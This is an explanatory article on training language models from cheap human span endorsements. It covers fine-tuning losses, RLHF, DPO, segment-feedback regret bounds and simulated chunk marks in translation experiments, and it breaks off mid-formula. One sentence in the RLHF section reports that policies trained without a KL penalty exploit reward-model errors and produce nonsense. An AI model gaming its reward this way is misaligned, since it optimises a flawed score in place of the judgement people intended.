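# Cheap human endorsements of text spans as feedback for training language models

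## What span endorsements are and how feedback trains a model

Developers first train a language model to continue text, using very large amounts of it, and then adjust the model with feedback. This feedback can be a person's judgement of something the model wrote or an example of what it should have written. A span endorsement is a form of feedback that takes little effort to give. A person reads the model's output and marks a continuous stretch of it, called a span, as acceptable as it stands. A span can be one word or several sentences, and marks can also be negative. A binary label takes even less effort. It is a single yes or no on the whole response, such as the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer.

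Suppose someone asks a model who was president of the United States in 2006 and gets this answer:

George W. Bush was president of the United States in 2006. He had been governor of Florida before his election and served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009.

The answer adapts one from the open model Tülu 3 405B, reproduced in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The clause about Florida is an addition. It is false because Bush governed Texas, which makes one of the answer's 31 words wrong.

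### Five kinds of feedback on one answer

An annotator, someone whose job is to judge model outputs, could respond to the Bush answer in any of these ways.

| Format | What the annotator does | What the developer gets | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | Writes "George W. Bush, who held office from 2001 to 2009" | A complete text to imitate | Which parts of the model's answer were wrong |
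| Post-edit (a direct correction) | Changes "Florida" to "Texas" | The place of the error and its repair | Whether the annotator checked the other words |
| Preference pair | Reads a second answer, "It was George W. Bush", and picks it as the better | An order between two answers | The reason, and whether either answer is good |
| Binary label | Presses thumbs-down | One verdict on 31 words | Where the fault lies |
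| Marked spans | Marks the Florida clause as bad and the clause about two terms as good | A verdict on each marked span | What should replace the bad clause, and the status of the unmarked words |

The formats also differ in how much the annotator has to know. To write a post-edit, the annotator has to know that Bush governed Texas. To mark the Florida clause as bad, they only need to remember that his brother governed Florida. An annotator who knows only the dates of the presidency can still endorse the last clause and leave the rest unmarked.

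*Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, applies several feedback formats to one bad translation. The Portuguese sentence praises Portuguese food as the best in the world, but the system's English reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". One format is a score, here 0.7, which doesn't show that the translation reverses the meaning. Another marks error spans, with "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. A third is a post-edit, which replaces those words with "best" and "is".

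The preprint of *Bridging the Gap* says that simpler feedback formats are easier to collect but hold less information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) counts this trade-off among the method's fundamental limits, which better practice cannot remove. Corrections take effort and depend on the annotator's skill. Labels take little effort, but the options may not fit what the annotator thinks. Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, which can reverse the result. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an annotator always rates action A at 1. Action B is worth 10, but the annotator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. The annotator therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, even though B's average rating is 4.

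Marked spans are an attractive option on this scale if they are as quick to collect as they seem. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses to give marks, reasons and a preference, and 419 seconds to give a preference alone. It is harder to tell whether the marks carry enough information to train and correct a model, because that depends on how training uses each judgement.

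### Tokens and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of response tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $\pi$ stands for policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs.

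After "He had been governor of", a model might give "Texas" a probability of 0.55 and "Florida" 0.30. It would then write "Florida" in about three of every ten samples. Every method of training from feedback works by changing probabilities like these.

Supervised fine-tuning moves them by imitation. The developer takes a reference output, a fixed text that a person has usually written, and adjusts $\theta$ to make that text more probable. The quantity to minimise, the loss, is

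$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the reference output contains "Texas" at this point, the token adds $-\log 0.55$, about 0.60, to the loss, and this term shrinks towards zero as the token's probability approaches one. Lambert describes this as a per-token update. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, a developer can use span marks by keeping the terms for endorsed tokens and dropping the others.

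Besides human-written text, developers can fine-tune a model on those of its own outputs that people labelled good. Fernandes and colleagues point out that this discards every output without a positive label, including any useful parts. For example, if someone gives the Bush answer a thumbs-down, developers discard its thirty good words along with the bad one.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

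Judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 preference pairs.

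The pairs train a reward model. This is a language model whose final layer produces a single number $r(x,y)$, a score for the response, in place of next-token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

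The subscripts $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises $-\log P$ over all the pairs. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Preference pairs can therefore teach a model which of two responses is better without establishing whether either is acceptable. An endorsement does provide information about acceptability, because a person judges the text without comparing it with another response.

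In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The goal is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, models often learn to produce nonsense, because the reward model only approximates human judgement and the policy is trained to exploit its errors.

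A reference output is a text used as a training target or a scoring key. A reference model, despite the similar name, is a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this copy stays fixed while the policy changes. It is used only to measure how far the policy has moved, so its answers don't have to be good.

RLHF works, at least in the judgement of the people who supplied the feedback. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the large GPT-3. So judgements that each carry little information can improve a model a lot when there are enough of them. Not all of the improvement came from training on comparisons, though, since InstructGPT had already learned from written demonstrations.

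The weakness lies in credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an output caused a good or bad judgement. In the InstructGPT set-up the reward model scores a response once, at the end. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for this step, multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability (the direction in which to move the parameters to make the response more likely) by its score $h(x,y)$:

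$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the same score multiplies every token's term. A negative score lowers the probability of "he served two terms" along with that of "Florida". Training treats the two phrases differently only after many samples, as answers with "Texas" get better scores than answers with "Florida". Ouyang and colleagues used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adds a learned estimate of the score still to come. That estimate can assign credit more finely, but it too is trained on scores for whole responses.

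Developers now often add another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where a program can check the answer. Lambert treats it as a complement to RLHF, which is still used for preferences that are hard to quantify. Human marks matter most for those preferences, because a program can't check them.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Their method (DPO) starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a factor $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

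$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Let $m(y)$ be the distance that a response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model:

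$$m(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. In words, training widens the gap between the preferred response and the other one, where each response counts by how much more or less likely it has become than it was under the reference model. At the start the policy and the reference model are the same, $m$ is zero for both responses, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each pair also carries a weight in the update, large while the policy still ranks the pair the wrong way round and small once it has the order right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. In their tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO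 did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores on-policy data, meaning outputs sampled from the current version of the model. DPO also compares whole responses, but a developer can narrow the signal by choosing suitable pairs. For example, the Bush answer and its post-edited version, which has "Texas" in place of "Florida", are identical up to that word, so the earlier tokens cancel out of the loss. The loss then depends on the probabilities of the differing word and of the text that follows it in each version. Two answers sampled separately usually diverge within a few words, after which almost nothing cancels. DPO can't use a single thumbs-down, because there is no second response to compare. It also can't use a marked span until a person or program produces a second version of it.

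### Where span marks came from

The idea of using highlights against the credit assignment problem is older than these methods. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with a simple classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Besides the label, an annotator highlighted the passages that justified it, which the researchers named rationales. They then deleted one rationale at a time from a review and required the classifier to become less sure of its verdict:

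$$c\,(w \cdot d - w \cdot d') \ge \mu$$

Here $d$ represents the words of the review, $d'$ the same review without one rationale, $w$ the classifier's weights, $c$ the label (+1 or −1), and $\mu$ the required margin. The method allows some violations of the margin but penalizes them.

With 1,600 training reviews, adding rationales (highlighted passages) raised accuracy on held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. Adding them to only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. A classifier trained on the rationales alone did worse than one trained on complete reviews without rationales, so they helped by pointing to the words that mattered within the full text. These results come from one diligent annotator, a member of the research team, who marked 1,800 reviews with between eight and nine rationales each. In a separate trial, marking rationales roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators.

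These highlights picked out evidence for a label in text that people had written. They were not yet endorsements, because a passage could be strong evidence for a negative label. In *Touch-Based Pre-Post-Editing of Machine Translation Output* (Marie and Max, 2015), users selected the correct parts of a machine's translation. Selecting a part meant that it could stay in the output, as in the Bush example.

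### What an unmarked span means

An annotator who marks only the Florida clause as bad leaves 22 words unmarked. They may have checked those words and found them correct, doubted the dates but not marked them, or stopped reading at "Florida". The record looks the same in each case. Post-edits are ambiguous in the same way, since the editor may never have considered the words they left unchanged.

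Instructions often don't require annotators to mark every span that qualifies. Zaidan and colleagues told theirs that they need not mark everything and could skim sections that looked unpromising, such as plot summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask for complete marking either. On 277 responses, their annotators marked 1,303 spans they disliked and 145 they liked, about 4.7 and 0.5 per response. People seem more likely to mark a span when something is wrong, so these counts don't show that the responses had nine times as many faults as merits. The researchers also note that an annotator might well have agreed with marks that only another annotator made.

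A developer has to decide how training should treat text that an annotator left unmarked. If training treats it as good, it reinforces every error the annotator missed. If training leaves it out, the model learns nothing from the 22 words of the Bush answer, although they are all correct. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) built a statistical model of how a given annotator chooses what to highlight in their film reviews. A missing highlight then becomes weak evidence, with a strength that depends on how thorough that annotator tends to be. An explicit endorsement is more direct. One extra mark on "he served two terms" records that a person judged that span acceptable, though the opening sentence remains as uncertain as before.

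## Theory: what several yes-or-no marks tell a learner that one does not

A thumbs-down on a twelve-sentence answer gives a learning algorithm little information about which sentences are faulty. If one faulty sentence is enough for a thumbs-down, any of 4,095 combinations of sentences could be to blame (every combination of the twelve except the empty one). If the annotator instead labels the answer in six pairs of sentences and gives only one pair a thumbs-down, three possibilities remain, because the fault could be in the first sentence of that pair, the second, or both. Narrowing down the candidates like this is called credit assignment, and it takes more answers when each label covers a whole response.

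A label on every step would show which steps deserve credit. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls such labels the gold standard for credit assignment, but an expensive one, because a human expert or a formal verifier has to check each step. Span marks fall between labeling every step and giving the whole response one label.

### The segment feedback model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), Du, Winnicki and colleagues worked out how much the intermediate options help. In their model, a learner goes through episodes of $H$ steps. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and earns a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. Each episode is divided into $m$ segments of equal length, and the learner gets feedback at the end of each segment. In text generation, an episode is one response, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action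 is the next token. For simplicity, the examples below treat a whole sentence as one step.

The feedback comes in two forms. Under sum feedback, the learner sees the total reward of the segment plus some noise. Under binary feedback, it sees only yes or no, and the probability of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{segment}} r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry model, called the sigmoid.

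Du and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward that the learner loses over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. Their algorithm for binary feedback estimates the rewards that best explain all the labels so far, adds random noise in proportion to its uncertainty, and then follows the policy that would be best if the noisy estimates were true. The upper bound on its regret contains the factor

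$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

multiplied by terms that grow much more slowly. They also proved a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor, so in the hardest cases no algorithm can avoid it. Under sum feedback the best achievable regret grows with $\sqrt{HK}$, and the number of segments hardly matters.

### Why long segments waste binary labels

The exponential comes from the sigmoid, which is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. With $H = 12$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, we can compare a segment in which every sentence earns 1 with the same segment when one sentence earns 0.

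| Segments ($m$) | Sentences per label | Chance of a "no", all sentences good | Chance of a "no", one sentence worth 0 | $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.0006% | 0.0017% | 403 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |

When one label covers the whole answer, both versions get a "yes" almost every time. An annotator would have to label the weaker version about 60,000 times to expect a single "no". When each label covers two sentences, a pair from the weaker version gets a "no" more than a quarter of the time, and the difference begins to show after a few dozen labels.

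The slope of the sigmoid at a total of $x$ is $1/(e^x + e^{-x} + 2)$, which is close to $e^{-x}$ for large $x$. The number of labels needed to detect a small difference therefore grows as $e^x$. Errors in an estimate shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so the regret includes a factor of $e^{x/2}$. Setting $x = Hr_{\max}/m$ gives the factor in the last column.

The factor of 148 comes from a bound, not a measurement, and nobody should expect six labels per answer to speed up learning that much compared with one. Du and colleagues also built their lower bound on a special case, in which the best action earns $r_{\max}$ at every step and the alternatives earn only slightly less. Every episode is therefore nearly perfect, and every total is far out on the flat part of the curve. An answer with seven good sentences and five bad ones has a total of 2, where even a single label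 is informative. The model thus predicts that extra labels help most when outputs are almost entirely good or almost entirely bad.

Du and colleagues tested the prediction in an artificial environment with 9 states, 5 actions, 100 steps per episode and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, averaging 20 runs of 30,000 episodes. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose, especially between one and twenty. With one segment, the factor in the bound is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, whereas the most any learner could lose in those runs is 3 million. The bound has the right shape, but it is far too large to estimate the actual regret.

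Under sum feedback, a segment's total changes by the same amount when a sentence gets worse, however long the segment is, so there is no flat region. More segments mean more observations, but each one covers fewer steps and so contributes less to an estimate of the episode's total. Since the learner only needs to predict that total, the two effects cancel. In a second experiment, with 3 states and 1,000 episodes, regret barely changed with the number of segments. The binary case is closer to what annotators do, because they give verdicts rather than noisy totals of an underlying reward.

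### From small tables to text

The results of Du and colleagues assume a separate unknown reward for every combination of state and action. This is unworkable for text, because the state includes everything written so far and almost never repeats. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the reward as a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so a label on one state carries information about others with similar features. The exponential factor remains under binary feedback, and the lower bound contains a matching factor. The number of segments still makes little difference under sum feedback.

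The learner may also have to learn how its actions change the state. This adds a term to the regret bound that grows with $d^2H^2\sqrt{K}$, and extra labels do little to reduce it. Text generation mostly avoids this term because the next state is the current text with the chosen token appended, except when a user's reply or a tool's output comes between the model's tokens. A larger gap between the theory and practice is that Liu and colleagues fix the features in advance, whereas a reward model built on a language model learns them during training.

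Extra labels also cost extra work, which a count of episodes hides. The lower bound that Liu and colleagues proved for binary feedback is of order

$$d\,\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)\sqrt{Km}$$

With a fixed total of $N = Km$ labels, the loss per episode then scales as $m\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)/\sqrt{N}$. In the twelve-sentence example, the numerator is 403 for one label per answer, 22 for three, 16 for six and 20 for twelve. If this scaling holds in practice, six labels on each of 1,000 answers are better than one label on each of 6,000, but labelling every sentence separately brings no further gain. The calculation assumes every label takes the same effort, although a person who has already read the whole answer may need little time to add more labels.

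These results depend on $r_{\max}$, which neither group estimated from human judgements. If a sentence could shift the total by only 0.1, the factor for a single label on twelve sentences would be 1.8, and splitting the answer would hardly be worth the effort. Liu and colleagues also used $r_{\max} = 0.1$ in their main experiments, with 24 steps. As the number of segments rose, the factor fell only from 3.3 to 1.05, but regret still fell substantially.

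### How real marks differ from the model

Annotators mark segments of unequal length. They may, for example, endorse a whole paragraph and then mark two single words as wrong. Liu and colleagues extended the analysis to segments of any length and found that each segment adds a term of about $e^{\ell r_{\max}}$, where $\ell$ is its length, so one long segment can dominate. With three labels for twelve sentences and $r_{\max} = 1$, this part of the bound is about eleven times as large for lengths of 10, 1 and 1 as for 4, 4 and 4. Equal segments also gave the lowest regret in their experiments. They leave open whether this advantage is a property of the problem or a limit of their method of proof, since a better algorithm might benefit from well-chosen cuts.

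Selective marking breaks a more basic assumption of the model with unequal segments. The learner may choose where to cut after seeing the whole episode, but it must do so before any label arrives. The proof uses this to show that errors in the labels average out to zero. A human annotator, however, chooses a span because of a judgement already formed while reading. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, annotators mostly marked what they disliked. An algorithm that treated such marks as a random sample of the text would conclude that the text was much worse than it was.

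The sigmoid allows only for independent mistakes. An annotator who wrongly believes that George W. Bush governed Florida will endorse that claim every time, so more labels from the same person make the learner more confident in the error.

Annotators may not reach a verdict by adding up merits and faults. In the model, eleven good sentences and one falsehood add up to 10, and the answer gets a yes 99.995% of the time. A careful fact-checker who noticed the falsehood would say no. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analysed this stricter rule, under which an episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds. They proved that an algorithm learning from a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ labelled episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps, to learn anything useful. For example, if each of twelve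 steps has one right and one wrong option and the data contain random choices, only one episode in 4,096 gets a yes, and all the others get the same uninformative no. If the annotator applied the same rule to pairs of steps, one pair in four would get a yes. The argument for span marks is therefore stronger, if anything, when people judge by the worst fault than when they weigh faults against merits.

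### Whether whole-response labels could be enough

There is also a theoretical case against collecting finer labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start from a dataset in which each episode has only a total reward $R$. They look for the per-step rewards whose sums best fit those totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{\text{episodes}} \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) - R\Big)^2$$

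The estimated rewards can then replace step labels in any standard algorithm. Jia and colleagues proved that the penalty for this substitution grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. Ren and Xie later showed that the penalty for summed rewards is one extra factor of $H$ compared with a reward at every step. Their result is less favourable to whole-episode totals than that of Du and colleagues, probably because they allow the label on a long episode to be much noisier.

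These guarantees require good coverage, which means the data must contain the steps a better policy would take often enough to learn from them. A regression can separate "Florida" from "he served two terms" only if some answers contain one phrase without the other. Jia and colleagues showed that the data need only cover individual steps in the states where they occur, not whole episodes, which can be exponentially harder to cover. For text, however, the state at the last token includes the entire response, so covering that step means covering the episode. This removes the advantage unless the learner can treat different texts as similar.

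Both papers extend their results to preference pairs. These still don't show which sentence made the difference, but they partly avoid the problem of flat sigmoids because they depend only on the gap between two scores. For example, answers with total scores of 12 and 11 would both almost always get a thumbs-up, but the higher-scoring one would win a direct comparison 73% of the time.

Early experiments in mathematics gave mixed results. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), reward models trained only on final answers came close to the judgements of step-based feedback, though the researchers expected a weaker match outside mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two kinds of label on identical sets of solutions, using step labels from a large reward model instead of people. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size.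 Jia and colleagues suspect that any such gap comes from weak algorithms, not from a lack of information in the outcome labels.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, offers a better algorithm of this kind, called temporally coherent reward modelling. A standard reward model learns only from its score at the last token, and its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, trains the score $r_t$ after $t$ tokens to predict the final score $r_T$. He adds two penalties to the usual loss on preference pairs, for both responses in each pair:

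$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + a\sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \text{sg}[r_T]\big)^2 + b\sum_{t<T}\big(r_t - \text{sg}[r_{t+1}]\big)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the weights $a$ and $b$ were 0.01 and 0.1. $\text{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that training treats the bracketed score as a fixed target. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so if half the answers with a certain opening end up with a score of 4 and half with 0, the score after that opening should be 2. The change in score at each token, $r_t - r_{t-1}$, is the credit or blame for that token. When a model listed the Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

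Nikulkov trained these models on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, holding back a tenth to test how often they picked the better response from only the first half of each. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on the half responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed at about 93.5%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter one, accuracy on the half responses rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

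The method scored 44.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in step-by-step mathematical solutions, after training on solutions labelled only by their final answers. Reward models trained on step labels scored between 26.6 and 78.3. Step labels don't guarantee a better result, since the two lowest-scoring of these models use the same base model as Nikulkov's version, Llama 3.1 8B. But the method scored only 23.7 after training on general preference data, the kind of feedback closest to a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer.

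The derived scores also differ from endorsements because they predict how a response will turn out, based on how similar responses in the training data continued. A correct sentence that often comes before mistakes will lower the score, even though a person would mark it as acceptable. In Nikulkov's own tests, the scores were only approximately the averages they should be, and they left some of the information in the text unused.

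When Nikulkov used the new reward model to train a language model with PPO, a judge model preferred the result in 33.7% of comparisons and the output of standard training in 34.3%, a statistical tie. However, in the leanest set-up, the new method reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%. PPO used the intermediate scores only to estimate the score still to come, and the reward itself still came at the last token. Nikulkov leaves training on token-level rewards to future work, but experiments with human span labels have already done this.

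## Simulated marks: machine translation experiments without annotators

Some of the earliest experiments on training with marked spans had no annotators. They used machine translation, where large collections of sentences already come with human translations. A program can compare a system's output with the human translation and mark what matches, in place of a person who would read the output and endorse the good parts. These experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and used small recurrent networks called LSTMs. The transformers behind today's language models have long since replaced LSTMs, so the scores are out of date, but the losses work for any model that assigns probabilities to tokens.

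### The weighted likelihood

The simplest way to train on endorsements comes from Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, who worked at eBay. They took the usual fine-tuning objective, applied it to the model's own translation instead of a human one, and gave each word a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PF}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

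Here $x$ is the source sentence and $y$ is the model's translation. The weight $w_t$ is 1 if the user marked the word at position $t$ as correct, and 0 if the user left it unmarked. Training maximizes the sum.

Suppose the model translates "Die Krise ist bald vorüber" (the crisis will soon be over) as "The crisis is above soon", and a reader endorses every word except "above". With invented probabilities, the sum has these terms:

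| Word | Probability | Weight | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.9 | 1 | −0.11 |
| crisis | 0.6 | 1 | −0.51 |
| is | 0.8 | 1 | −0.22 |
| above | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| soon | 0.3 | 1 | −1.20 |

The total is −2.04, and training moves it towards zero by making the four endorsed words more probable. The effect is strongest on endorsed words that had a low probability, because the gradient on a word's raw score (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) is one minus the word's probability. The gradient is 0.7 for "soon" and 0.1 for "The".

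The word "above" is left out of the sum but stays in the text, so when the model predicts "soon", its input still contains "The crisis is above". Training therefore raises the probability of "soon" after a wrong word. To test how much this matters, Petrushkov and colleagues replaced the unmarked words with random noise. Translation quality fell only slightly, which suggests that a correct chunk is useful even in a very poor translation.

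A weight of 0 also does nothing to directly lower the probability of the error, "above". *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) later reported some success with negative weights for marked errors. With a weight of 0, the model can learn to write "over" only from sentences where it has already done so. In the training data, nine reference translations had "over" for "vorüber", and the starting model had got the word right in three of those sentences. After training on marks, the model translated "Die Krise ist vorüber" as "The crisis is over", while a model trained on the same kind of data without marks wrote "The crisis is above all".

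The same formula covers feedback that takes less effort to give. If every weight is 1, the model trains on its own output, which is known as self-training. If all the words in a sentence share one weight, the formula describes a binary label.

### A program in place of the annotator

No public collection of human span marks existed, so Petrushkov and colleagues generated marks from reference translations, using two rules. One marked every output word that occurred anywhere in the reference. The other marked only the longest unbroken run of words that the output shared with the reference. If the reference for the example above were "The crisis is over soon", the first rule would mark four words and the second would mark only "The crisis is".

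A simulation like this can show whether a model can learn from clean marks, but not which words people would mark, how often they would be wrong or how long they would take. Kreutzer and colleagues later judged such matching "overly harsh" on valid translations.

The task was to adapt a general translation system to a particular domain. Petrushkov and colleagues first trained a model on general text, then had it translate sentences from the new domain, marked these translations and continued training on them. For German to English, they used 1.8 million general sentence pairs and 800,000 from news. For English to Spanish, they used 2.7 million general pairs and 1.5 million from online commerce, eBay's field.

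They measured quality mainly with BLEU, which scores translations by their overlap with references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, describe how it works. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Repeating a word more often than the reference does earns no extra credit. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty $B$ for output that is shorter than the reference:

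$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

In the example, four of the five words, two of the four pairs and one of the three triples match, but neither of the four-word sequences does, so the score is zero. BLEU makes sense only over many sentences, so Papineni and colleagues add up the counts for a whole test set before computing the shares. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

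| Training on the new domain | German–English | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.6 | 32.7 |
| Own translations without feedback (self-training) | 31.4 | 35.6 |
| Best whole-sentence label | 31.6 | 36.2 |
| Marks on all matching words | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| Marks on the longest matching chunk | 32.3 | 38.8 |
| Reference translations | 34.3 | 42.6 |

Chunk marks beat the best whole-sentence label by 0.7 points in one language pair and 2.6 in the other. That label was a yes if more than a third of the words in the translation matched the reference. Both kinds of feedback came from comparing the translation with the reference, but only the marks showed which words were good. Petrushkov and colleagues think marks work because many chunks are translated the same way whatever surrounds them, so endorsing a chunk in one sentence also improves the translation of others.

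Self-training alone, which uses no feedback, accounted for nearly half of the English–Spanish gain. Training on references was still far better than training on marks. Relative to self-training, marks gave about 30% of the improvement that references gave in German–English, and 45% in English–Spanish.

The experiment also didn't account for the time human marking would take. The program marked all 1.5 million sentences in the new domain, which would take one person more than 4,000 hours at an assumed ten seconds per sentence. The results don't show how much of the gain would remain with a few thousand marked sentences, which is closer to what a research group could realistically collect.

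### Missing marks and false marks

Real annotators overlook good words and endorse bad ones. Petrushkov and colleagues imitated both mistakes by corrupting the chunk marks. They deleted some correct marks in one series of runs, and in another they moved some marks to wrong words, which kept the total the same. In each row of this table, both columns have the same number of correct marks. Each cell gives BLEU for German–English, then English–Spanish.

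| Correct marks remaining | Other marks deleted | Other marks moved to wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.3 / 38.8 | – |
| 90% | – | 32.0 / 38.1 |
| 75% | 32.2 / 38.9 | 31.5 / 37.2 |
| 50% | 31.9 / 38.1 | 30.9 / 35.6 |
| 25% | 31.4 / 36.7 | – |

False marks did more harm than missing ones. Deleting a quarter of the marks barely changed the scores, but moving a tenth of them to wrong words lowered the scores by 0.3 and 0.7 points. When half the marks were wrong, the English–Spanish system did no better than self-training, and the German–English system did worse. Moving half the marks leaves as many correct ones as deleting half, but it lowered the scores by a further 1.0 points in German–English and 2.5 in English–Spanish.

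This is because a missing mark only removes one term from the loss, and the remaining terms still favour correct words, whereas a false mark adds a term that makes an error more probable. This also explains why marks that were half wrong helped no more than having no marks. In the English–Spanish data, the matching rules marked about 40% of the words, so self-training, which in effect endorses every word, also trains mostly on words the rules would have rejected. Some of those words were probably acceptable translations that differed from the reference, so the same proportion of genuine errors could do more harm.

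Petrushkov and colleagues suggest cleaning the feedback by combining marks from several users. Their results support a strict rule, such as training only on spans that two people have endorsed. This would remove some false marks, and although it would also discard many correct ones, that would do little harm. It would not remove false marks that most readers would make.

Researchers have since run similar tests on much larger models, with automatic checkers as the source of feedback. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in which the checker makes errors. They describe a checker by the quantity

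$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

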